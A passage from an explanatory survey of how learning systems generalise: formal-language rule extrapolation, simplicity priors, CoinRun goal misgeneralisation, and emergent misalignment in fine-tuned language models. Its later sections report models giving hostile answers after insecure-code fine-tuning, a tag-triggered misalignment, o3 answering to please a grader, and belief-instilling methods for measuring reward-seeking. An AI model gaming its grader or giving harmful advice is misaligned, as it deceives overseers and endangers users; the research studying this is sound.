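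The table shows how often the finished string kept the unbroken rule, averaged over the five runs. "Chance" is the score of a model that picks each symbol with equal probability.

| Rule to keep | Rule already broken | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50% | 86% | 68% | 59% | 45% |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
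| Equal numbers of a and b | a's before b's | 15% | 38% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Square brackets paired and nested | Round brackets paired and nested | 13% | 54% | 69% | 64% | 98% |
| Equal numbers of a, b and c | Alphabetical order | 0.3% | 7% | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Square brackets paired | Round brackets paired | 13% | 100% | 77% | 68% | 98% |

The Transformer did best on the language of equal a's and b's. It did worst on the two languages that require an even number of a's, a parity rule that is hard for a Transformer to compute in one pass. Even on legal prompts in those languages, it followed the rule only 39% and 16% of the time. A network cannot extend a rule it has not learned, so these two results are weak evidence about extrapolation.

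The bracket languages are an easier test than they seem. Every impossible prompt in them starts with a stray closing round bracket, followed by an opening square bracket and some matched pairs. Without the stray bracket, the prompt is an ordinary legal beginning. A network that ignores the stray bracket and completes the rest as it would any legal prompt will therefore keep the rule for square brackets.

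### How to read the 66%

Chance is a low baseline for the language of equal a's and b's. Each test prompt was a string of eight letters. Five of the 256 possible strings, from aaaaaaaa to aaaabbbb, can begin a legal string, which leaves 251 prompts that cannot. Of these, 69 already contain four a's and four b's, so a network that always stops immediately satisfies the counting rule in 27.5% of cases. The linear model did this and got exactly that score, and Mamba did only slightly better, at 30%.

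A simple program that writes b until the counts match and then stops would do about as well as the Transformer. It correctly completes every legal prompt. On impossible prompts, it satisfies the counting rule whenever there are at least as many a's as b's, as in 158 of the 251 (63%). On the rest, including bbaab, it writes b's forever. Mészáros and colleagues scored only continuations that ended, so the 63% is not strictly comparable with the Transformer's 66%. Results for each prompt would show whether the Transformer ever adds the extra a's that prompts like bbaab require.

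The ranking is also uncertain. The researchers report the highest accuracies they observed, and the five runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 percentage points for the Transformer and 21 for the LSTM. In these results, the networks always chose the most probable next symbol. When they drew each symbol at random according to its probability, the LSTM appeared to do best overall.

In a pilot study, 14 people completed an online questionnaire about two of the languages. They saw three example strings from each language and were then asked to finish new ones "as you see fit". In the language of equal a's and b's, they kept the counting rule 42% of the time and put a's before b's within their own continuation 62% of the time. In the first parity language, they kept the number of a's even 65% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from so few people,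 and the comparison with networks is loose because the people saw far fewer examples and had shorter prompts. Still, the results don't suggest that keeping the counting rule is the obvious choice.

### A norm for impossible prompts

Mészáros and colleagues chose to study rule extrapolation because it seemed rational, or at least desirable, but they acknowledge that they had no principle to justify this. They therefore propose a norm based on Solomonoff's universal prior.

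The first difficulty is that ordinary probability does not define how an impossible prompt continues. The probability of a next symbol is the probability of the prompt with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the prompt. For an impossible prompt, this is zero divided by zero. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues had already pointed out in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) that even a perfect score on training and test strings therefore does not constrain how a model continues such prompts.

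The norm avoids the division by using complete sets of conditional predictions, which give a probability for every next symbol after every prompt, including impossible ones. Two sets can agree on all legal strings but differ on impossible prompts. In the simplest example, which is another form of the frozen bit, the first symbol is always 1 in training. One set predicts that 0 will follow an initial 0, while the other predicts 1.

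The norm has four steps:

1. List every set of conditional predictions that a program can compute, at least by ever closer approximation.
2. Give set i a starting weight of 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.
3. Multiply each weight by p_i(D), the probability that set i gives to the training data D, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Call the results w(i|D).
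4. For a prompt x, predict the next symbol s with probability Σ_i w(i|D) × p_i(s|x).

The prompt does not affect the weights. Mészáros and colleagues justify this with a story in which Bob has a language model, his enemy Charlie alters one of its strings to make an impossible prompt, and Alice must predict how Bob's model will continue it. Alice learns nothing new about the model from the prompt, because Charlie made the change. The story fairly describes a laboratory test, but it fits less well when someone finds bbaab in a real text, because that person has evidence that the source does not always follow the order rule.

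No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, so the researchers offer it as a guide for judging practical models. They also acknowledge that on impossible prompts, the answer depends on the starting weights even with unlimited training data. Suppose a 60-bit program balances bbaab with an a, while a 50-bit program writes more b's. If they agree on all legal prompts, every training string multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the odds remain 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter program even if the training set grows from 128 strings to 128 million.

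Solomonoff's original method avoids this problem in the long run, because every symbol it predicts comes from the source it is learning about.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) addresses the same gap in a theory of how models respond to prompts with misspelled instructions. The usual formula for updating on evidence does not apply when such a prompt has zero probability. The paper adds an assumption that extends the odds smoothly from possible prompts to impossible ones.

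Mészáros and colleagues connect their norm to rule extrapolation only informally. Their evidence is a Transformer's predictions for all strings of eight letters at different stages of training. The Transformer first favoured strings with every a before every b, and later favoured only the one that also had equal numbers of each letter. They conclude that it learned the simpler rule first. But only 9 of the 256 strings obey the order rule, while 70 obey the counting rule, so learning the order rule improves predictions more. This could explain why the Transformer learned that rule first, even if it had no preference for simplicity.

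### Why keep the counting rule?

The training strings are equally compatible with the hypothesis that anything is allowed once a rule is broken. One argument against this hypothesis is its description length. A program that behaves arbitrarily after a violation has to detect the violation and switch to different behaviour, which usually takes more code than never checking.

But several programs never check, and they disagree about bbaab. Each of the following rules completes every legal prompt correctly.

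| Rule for continuing | What it adds to bbaab |
|---|---|
| Add whichever letter is scarcer until the counts match | a |
| Make the last run of b's as long as the last run of a's | b |
| Make every letter the opposite of its mirror image in the string | baa |
| Write b until the counts match | b's without end |

In many programming languages, the last rule would be shorter than the first because it always writes the same letter, with no need to work out which letter is scarcer. A preference for short programs could easily favour endless b's over the continuation that counts as rule extrapolation.

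The mirror rule and the order rule together define the same language as the counting rule and the order rule. Someone who had described the language using the mirror rule would reject bbaaba, because its second and second-to-last letters are both b, but would accept bbaabbaa. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that one could define the rules in several equivalent ways. As with green and grue, "keep the unbroken rule" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the description.

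Minimum-degree interpolation gives yet another continuation. Consider only prompts of five letters, and let xi be +1 if the ith letter is a and −1 if it is b. The rest of the string must contain x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 more b's than a's. The legal prompts are aaaaa, aaaab and aaabb. Their first three letters are always a, so the minimum-degree interpolator is 3 + x4 + x5. For bbaab it gives 3, so the continuation is bbb, the same as for aaaab.

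This is a good answer if bbaab is a misprint. The closest legal prompt is aaaab, which differs from it in two letters, while the other two differ in three. If each letter has a 10% chance of being wrong and the three legal prompts are equally common, there is an 82% chance that the original was aaaab and needed three more b's. This calculation doesn't predict how the networks in the experiment behave, because they also trained on strings of other lengths, in which b's occur earlier.

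Programmers handle the same issue by writing contracts for their code. An undated research note, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation*, describes a contract under which a program must complete a prompt legally whenever a legal completion exists. If none exists, the program may output anything or run forever. The note proposes sampling many programs that satisfy the contract and checking whether shorter ones keep at least one of the rules more often than longer ones on prompts with no legal completion. This would directly test whether description length favours rule extrapolation, but the note reports no results.

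Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, approach the question through a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums are consistent with both addition and "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant addition rather than quus. Barman and colleagues conclude that no finite set of test results can establish that a model has learned a rule.

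Kripke's answer was that a continuation is correct if a community that corrects its members' answers would accept it. This works for large sums, which people correct all the time. But nobody corrects continuations of bbaab, so we can't use this standard to judge them until the designers say what they want.

Barman and colleagues also report that models' accuracy collapses on sums longer than those in training. The collapse is evidence about the networks' inductive bias. The puzzle does not predict it, contrary to what they say, because the training sums are just as compatible with a network that adds long numbers correctly.

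### Guarantees for the shortest program

There are strong mathematical results in favour of choosing the shortest program that fits the data. If some program of length |h| bits is always right, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortest program that fits n examples has an error rate of at most

(|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 100-bit program, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.7%. *Shortest Program Interpolation Learning* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) covers the case where some labels are wrong. If a short program gives the correct labels but random errors flip a share L of them, the error rate of the shortest program that fits every label approaches 2L(1 − L), which is 18% when 10% of labels are flipped. To fit the wrong labels, the program in effect includes a random-looking correction that changes 10% of its answers. On new examples, these changes mostly do not coincide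 with the actual label errors, so the two error rates nearly add up. The program does worse than one that accepts some training errors, but much better than guessing.

These guarantees, like the one Wilson explains, cover only new data from the same source as the training data. An impossible prompt has probability zero under that source, so any continuation of it adds nothing to the error rate. The shortest program could write endless b's after bbaab and still satisfy the guarantee. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves a similar result, with the same limit, for the neural network with the shortest description among those that fit data generated by a short program.

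*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) extends Solomonoff's limit on total loss to labelled examples, which need not come from a fixed source. But the learner has to receive the correct label after each prediction and update on it. If the true program takes 50 bits, the learner could do no better than a coin flip on the first 50 impossible prompts and still stay within the limit. A network whose weights no longer change does not receive these corrections.

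A preference for short rules can cause errors on inputs from outside the training source. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language whose strings are 0s followed by equally many 1s. A learner that has to classify all strings of up to four symbols can simply list the two that are in the language, 01 and 0011. This list may take fewer bits than the general rule, but it wrongly rejects every longer string in the language.

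They also trained Transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions step by step. One type of network read all the steps written so far, while the other read only the part it was solving. In six experiments, the full text contained a clue that matched the answer throughout training but not in the final test. The networks that read everything were at least 99.7% accurate on familiar problems, but in the final test their accuracy fell to 0.3% to 15%, and they gave the clue's answer 70% to 99% of the time. The restricted networks could not see the clue and scored between 86% and 99.7%. As with Ma and colleagues' masks, the restriction worked because the designers knew which information the answer depended on.

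Short descriptions are still useful for learning a language. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) compared several penalties by further training networks that already handled artificial grammars perfectly. Penalising description length preserved the perfect solutions or made them more compact, while the usual penalties on large weights pushed the networks away from those solutions.

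### When the data settle a missing answer indirectly

Sometimes the rest of the data contains evidence about a missing example. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small Transformers to predict a row of cells that changes in steps. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value is the parity of its current value and those of its two neighbours. Gray hid the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by excluding it from the training loss wherever the pattern occurred.

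The hidden outcome still affects later steps, so if the network gets it wrong, it will also get later cells wrong, and those do count towards the score. A mathematical check confirmed that one step of data leaves the hidden outcome undetermined, but two steps determine it completely.

The Transformers could use this evidence, though not reliably. They recovered the hidden outcome in 8 of 80 short training runs. In longer runs on patterns where they had failed at first, they recovered it in 47 of 60. With a wider rule of 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, all ten networks succeeded when they trained on several steps at once, and none did when they trained on single steps.

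Methods that copy the most similar training example always get the hidden parity outcome wrong, because changing any one cell reverses the answer. The Transformers succeeded, so they can do more than copy similar cases when the data determine the answer. In the two-input product, by contrast, nothing else in the training data depended on the missing combination. Likewise, no legal string depends on what comes after bbaab.

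## A game agent trained with the coin always in the same place

The same kind of gap occurs when a network learns to act. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when it succeeds. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. If two events always happen together in training, the agent cannot learn from the rewards which one the designer wanted.

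An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this from a loss of competence. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept incurring penalties, which is goal misgeneralisation. A "goal" here is only a description that fits the behaviour, and the agent need not represent it internally or want anything.

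### The coin and the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

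Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right did almost as well, at 55.5%. The small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

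Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and then made the coin invisible. The agent's score hardly changed, so it had been hitting the coin mostly by accident. In Langosco and colleagues' own test, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a little influence on its behavior.

### What the degree-profile predicts

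Let x1 be +1 if the agent has reached the coin and −1 if not, and let x2 say the same about the end of the level. In training the two are always equal, like the sensors in the cold store. Counting success as +1 and failure as −1, every interpolator of degree 1 has the form

ax1 + (1 − a)x2.

With a = 1 the goal is the coin, and with a = 0 it is the end of the level. Both have degree 1, so the degree-profile has to decide, as it did for the sensors. The squared weight at degree 1 is

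a² + (1 − a)² = 2(a − 1/2)² + 1/2.

This is smallest at a = 1/2, which gives the even blend (x1 + x2)/2. The blend equals +1 if the agent reaches both the coin and the end, 0 if it reaches only one and −1 if it reaches neither. An agent that maximised it would reach both whenever it could. The trained agent behaved as if a were close to 0.

This comparison is loose because the theory of minimum-degree bias concerns functions fitted to labelled inputs, and the agent learned moves from images. The critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from the current image, allows a closer comparison. Under the even blend, the coin and the end of the level should contribute equally to this estimate. Langosco and colleagues checked 950 images and found that the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but a visible coin made no discernible difference.

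Even "the end of the level" covers more than one feature. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's value estimate was highest just to the left of the wall. The actor, which chooses moves, continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall, and the actor had learned to move right.

The blend is even only when each event has exactly one input. If m inputs mark the end of the level and one marks the coin, minimizing the sum of squared weights gives each input a weight of 1/(m + 1). With four inputs marking the end, the coin's share falls from a half to a fifth.

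### Predictive features and available features

Some features may also be easier for a network to use than others. Suppose s1 and s2 measure how easily it can use the coin and the end of the level, respectively. If these numbers replace the variances in the formula for frozen bits, the coin's share of the weight is a = s1/(s1 + s2). If the end of the level is nine times as easy to use as the coin, the coin gets a tenth of the weight.

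Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested this idea by separately varying a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In their artificial data, each example contained two clues to its class, spread over 100 inputs. When both clues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger numerical scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on that clue even if it was right less often than the other.

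The same happened with images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was a clue. A standard image classifier tended to rely on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable clue. In photographs of birds, the background misled classifiers less when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

The two clues sometimes conflicted in these training sets, so the data contained evidence about how reliable each one was. Linear networks used that evidence and showed little bias, but adding one layer of non-linear units was enough to produce the bias. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the data contain no such evidence and availability can have more influence on which of the two the agent learns to follow.

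Availability is hard to measure independently of predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a misleading feature rose as it correlated more closely with the correct label. The measure also failed to detect a misleading feature that the network learned later than another one.

### Two equally available features

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

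Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of this preference to how colour is encoded. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is full red plus full green, so a yellow line on a black background looks identical in the red and green grids. This is close to the two-bit problem with equal availability, and the even blend predicts that an agent trained on the yellow line will have no preference between a red line and a green one.

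The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Many had no strong preference between red and green, as the blend predicts. The others split roughly evenly between preferring red and preferring green. The blend therefore describes the group better than it describes each agent.

With textured backgrounds, most agents chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose a green line over the gem. The line's shape was the same in both tests, so a general preference for colour over shape cannot explain the difference. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, an exception that a formula for the typical agent would not have predicted.

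### Predicting preferences from training

The most systematic attempt at prediction so far is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 298 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one goal object and others had two in succession. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first.

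In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level, and each feature gains value in proportion to its strength. If features do not affect one another, this gives the same split as before, s1/(s1 + s2). The fitted strengths include 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. An agent trained on a red cross should put about two thirds of the value on the shape, and one trained on a red diamond should put slightly more than half on the colour. The real agents differed in the same direction, with the first strongly preferring crosses to red objects and the second strongly preferring red objects.

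The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It correctly identified the preferred object in 88% of cases with a clear preference, or 79% after the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model. In a stricter test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one goal and used it to predict the behaviour of agents with two. Its error was about half that of assuming all outcomes were equally likely.

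The model also explains how earlier learning can block later learning. Suppose all features are equally strong and the goal object's value must reach 1. Training on a red cross gives red and the cross 1/2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already supplies half the required value. The remaining half is split equally, so red rises to 3/4 and the ring gets only 1/4, instead of the 1/2 it would have got without the earlier training. Brown and Young observed this effect in their agents, but it contributed little overall, since a version of the model that ignored training order was almost as accurate.

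Blocking may help to explain CoinRun. Moving right brings the agent closer to the reward from the first step, while touching the coin happens only once, at the end. Once the agent has learned that moving right leads to reward, the coin adds little to its predictions. Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments fits this account. They rewarded an agent only for opening chests, which each used up a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. Picking up keys had been a frequent early step towards reward during training. But neither experiment varied how early a feature predicted reward while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

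A single weight for each goal may not be enough to explain an agent's choices. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained with a piece of cheese always near the top right corner of a maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy, and the straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps to it. The agent was therefore doing more than weighing two fixed values against the length of each route, and the sight of nearby cheese seems to have changed which goal it pursued.

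### When a few levels separate the goals

If training includes a level in which the agent reaches the coin but not the end and receives the reward, then a − (1 − a) must equal 1, so a = 1. One such level is enough to make the coin the goal of the minimum-degree interpolator.

Real agents needed more than one example with the coin moved, but not many. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often, and moving the coin in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a level. The amount of variation needed depends on the task, though. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

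*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels separates the intended goal from a substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most α on average, so training that stops within α of the best possible score can produce such an agent. In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in more than half of the levels where it has been moved, so if the coin were moved in 2% of training levels, the agent would lose less than 1% of the reward. The theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, and Langosco and colleagues' agents did better than this worst case.

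Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An opponent looks for levels where the gap is large, so an agent that ignores the coin soon faces many levels where the coin has moved. They prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within ε of its minimum, the agent's score is within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this type misgeneralised less than standard training but did not eliminate the problem. The method also requires levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and the reward in those levels must be correct. If the coin can never move before deployment, an agent pursuing either goal has zero regret, and the opponent cannot use regret to expose the wrong one.

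### Is "reach the end" a mistake?

The agent was wrong by the designers' standard, because they wanted it to get the coin. But "reach the end" fits the training data as well as "get the coin" does, since both worked in the same levels and the rewards did not distinguish between them. If the designers had wanted the agent to finish levels and had used the coin only as a marker, the same training would have produced the same agent, and they would have been satisfied with it.

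A person would probably go for the coin, but they would be relying on knowledge from outside the game. Similarly, a hotel guest who always finds the breakfast trolley at the end of the corridor will stop if it is halfway along one morning, because she knows that eating, not reaching the end of the corridor, relieves her hunger. The CoinRun agent started with random weights and had no comparable knowledge about coins.

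The agent's complete disregard for the coin is harder to defend. When two goals fit the data equally well and an agent can achieve both, pursuing both is safer than betting on one. An agent following the even blend would pursue both, so here the minimum-degree interpolator would have been a better guide than what the network learned. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to build an agent that maximised the average of two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. It got the coin in 65.4% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their method also used images from the test levels, though without any rewards.

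An average does not help when the agent has to choose between goals, such as a yellow gem and a red line, so someone has to say which goal was meant. With Armstrong and colleagues' method, a person can look at one image for each candidate reward and pick the one that represents success. After that one choice and further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

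## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which began with random weights, a language model has usually learned a great deal before it is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset, often about a single subject. If every example is a medical question, the data do not determine how the model should later answer questions about money or history. If a bias towards low degree also governs fine-tuning, it should predict how far the new behaviour spreads to other subjects.

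### A context that never changes

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on cooking questions answered in rhyming verse. Let c be +1 if a question is about cooking and −1 otherwise, and let y be +1 for a rhyming answer and −1 for an ordinary one. Every training example has c = +1 and y = +1, so the rules y = 1 and y = c both fit.

| Rule | Polynomial | Degree | Answer to a tax question |
|---|---|---|---|
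| Always rhyme | y = 1 | 0 | Rhymes |
| Rhyme only about cooking | y = c | 1 | Ordinary |

The context c is a frozen bit, so the minimum-degree interpolator leaves it out and answers the tax question in verse. The algebra is the same whether y = +1 stands for an honest answer or a dangerous one, so a learner with this bias would generalize good and bad behaviour equally far.

Developers often rely on fine-tuned behavior spreading to new subjects. They cannot write examples of polite refusals for every subject, so they write some and hope the model will refuse politely elsewhere too. But a company that fine-tunes a model on cooking answers written in verse may want verse everywhere or only in recipes, and its examples would be the same in both cases.

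### Insecure code and hostile answers

The best-known test trained a model on harmful behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that each contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests.

The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful. They included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. Neither the original GPT-4o nor a version fine-tuned on secure code gave such answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues call this spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behaviour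 "emergent misalignment".

The context-bit model predicts the direction of this result but not its size. A strict minimum-degree learner would misbehave about 80% of the time in every context. If we write the rate of bad behaviour as a + bc, where c is 1 in the training context and −1 elsewhere, the two figures give a + b = 0.8 and a − b = 0.2, so a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. The context term therefore supplies three eighths of the 0.8 total. That share would be zero if the bad behaviour spread completely and one half if it did not spread at all, so the result is closer to no spreading. The comparison is rough because one figure counts flawed code and the other counts harmful answers.

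The prediction depends on which label we choose for y. A reply about boredom can't contain a security flaw, so y has to stand for something broader than insecure code, such as "harms the user". If y stood for "leaves a password unprotected", nothing could carry over to other subjects. The training examples fit both labels, as with green and grue.

A single context bit also gives the same prediction for every question outside the training subject, but the behaviour actually spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before the narrow fine-tuning. These recordings partly predicted how well aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterwards. What the model had learned earlier therefore helps determine where the behaviour spreads.

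Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning changed internal activity on training questions and on unrelated test questions. The overlap was moderate to high, but it would have been complete if fine-tuning had added exactly the same change in every context, as a degree-0 rule would. They then varied the learning schedule to look for a different solution, but found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

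We have less evidence on whether good behaviour also generalises from narrow data, though some results are consistent with it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored the alignment of misaligned models by fine-tuning them again on a few hundred harmless examples. But those models had behaved well before the harmful training, and restoring earlier behaviour may be easier than getting new behaviour to generalise.

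### Measuring the broad and the narrow solution

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with simpler data. They fine-tuned open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights.

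Soligo, Turner and colleagues next asked why a model trained only on bad medical advice doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), they trained a model that did learn this narrow behaviour by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. This shows that the network can represent the narrow solution.

They could then compare the two solutions directly:

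- **Size.** For a given size of change to the model, the broad solution fitted the medical examples better.
- **Stability.** When the researchers added random noise to the learned change, the fit of the narrow solution deteriorated faster.
- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted back towards the broad one.

The first result resembles what happens in random-feature models, where low-degree terms need smaller weights, because the rule without the context also needs a smaller change. But Soligo and colleagues measured the size of the change, not the degree of a polynomial. The broad solution could also need a smaller change because it has a short description or uses a feature that earlier training had made easy to use.

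They have some evidence for the last of these. The broad change affected the model's predictions on ordinary text more than the narrow one did, which suggests that the broad change uses a distinction the model already needed for predicting text. Novels, for example, contain many more characters who are malicious in everything they do than characters who are malicious only about medicine.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that the researchers found the narrow solution with a penalty that also served other purposes, so a smaller or more stable narrow solution may exist. The drift back to the broad solution is better evidence because it shows which way ordinary training moves a model that already has the narrow behaviour.

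### Contrasting examples

Betley and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a context did vary. The training answers contained security flaws when the coding request included a fixed tag, and were secure otherwise. Let t be +1 when the tag is present and k be +1 when the request is about code. All the training requests have k = +1 and the right output is t, so the minimum-degree interpolator is t, which does not depend on k.

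This predicts that, on questions that are not about code, the model will misbehave when the tag is present and answer normally when it is absent. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about half of the selected questions when they contained the tag, and to fewer than one in a thousand when they did not. The training data varied the tag but were always about code, and the misbehaviour stayed limited to prompts with the tag while spreading to other subjects. Of these experiments, this one matches the context-bit model most closely.

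### Changing the prompt used in training

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure answers, but changed the prompts so that each user explained they needed the flawed code for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned.

The simple context-bit model gets this wrong. The explanation was present in every training example, so it is a frozen bit. A learner that ignored it would have learned the same thing as before, to write insecure code for anyone.

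The prediction improves if we apply the bias to the change that fine-tuning makes, and not to the behaviour as a whole. Suppose that before fine-tuning a model shows a behaviour at rate r1 with a certain prompt and at rate r0 without it. Fine-tuning with that prompt raises the first rate to t. The change of lowest degree adds the same amount in both contexts, so the rate without the prompt becomes

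r0 + (t − r1).

If the model writes insecure code 2% of the time with or without the prompt, and training raises this to 100%, the added 98 points apply whether or not the prompt is present. But if the prompt asks for insecure code and the model already complies 90% of the time, training adds only 10 points, so the rate without the prompt rises from 2% to 12%. Rates do not add up this neatly in practice, but the rate without the prompt still rises less when the training prompt asks for insecure code.

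Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this effect into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish in each prompt. Without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered English questions in capital letters but mostly in English. Similarly, training with an instruction to misbehave reduced emergent misalignment once the instruction was removed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts worked better if they elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. The formula predicts this, since a higher r1 leaves less to add.

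The method is only a partial remedy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites later work in which inoculated models still generalised in undesirable ways.

### Learning to please the grader

The experiments so far used examples of the desired output. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a grader, usually another program such as a set of tests for computer code, scores the result. The model can then learn to do at least two things, what its developers intend or what the grader rewards. Both produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Training left the same ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level, but the designers could resolve it by moving the coin, and they have no equivalent step here.

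In language-model training, the grader determines the reward, so a model that correctly anticipates the grader's judgement never loses reward by following it. Making the grader more accurate only makes its judgement match the developers' intended goal more often. When the grader makes a mistake, training favours the model that follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues conclude that widening the range of training tasks, the usual remedy for a misleading goal, may fail here.

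They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it predicts the grader will reward. A model can earn high rewards without doing this, for example if it has learned good habits. The definition covers both models that treat approval as an end in itself and models that seek approval to protect some other goal.

Some models already act openly on information about a grader. A late version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and returned 4. Such cases are hard to count reliably, because a model may act on such information without mentioning it, or may recognise the situation as a test.

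Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a way round this. They write large numbers of artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that present a false claim as fact, and fine-tune the model on them. One copy of the model learns that its grader prefers a certain programming style and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. Neither claim appears in the prompt when the researchers test the two copies. The "grader gap" is

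The measure is the rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users do not, minus the rate when users prefer it and the grader does not.

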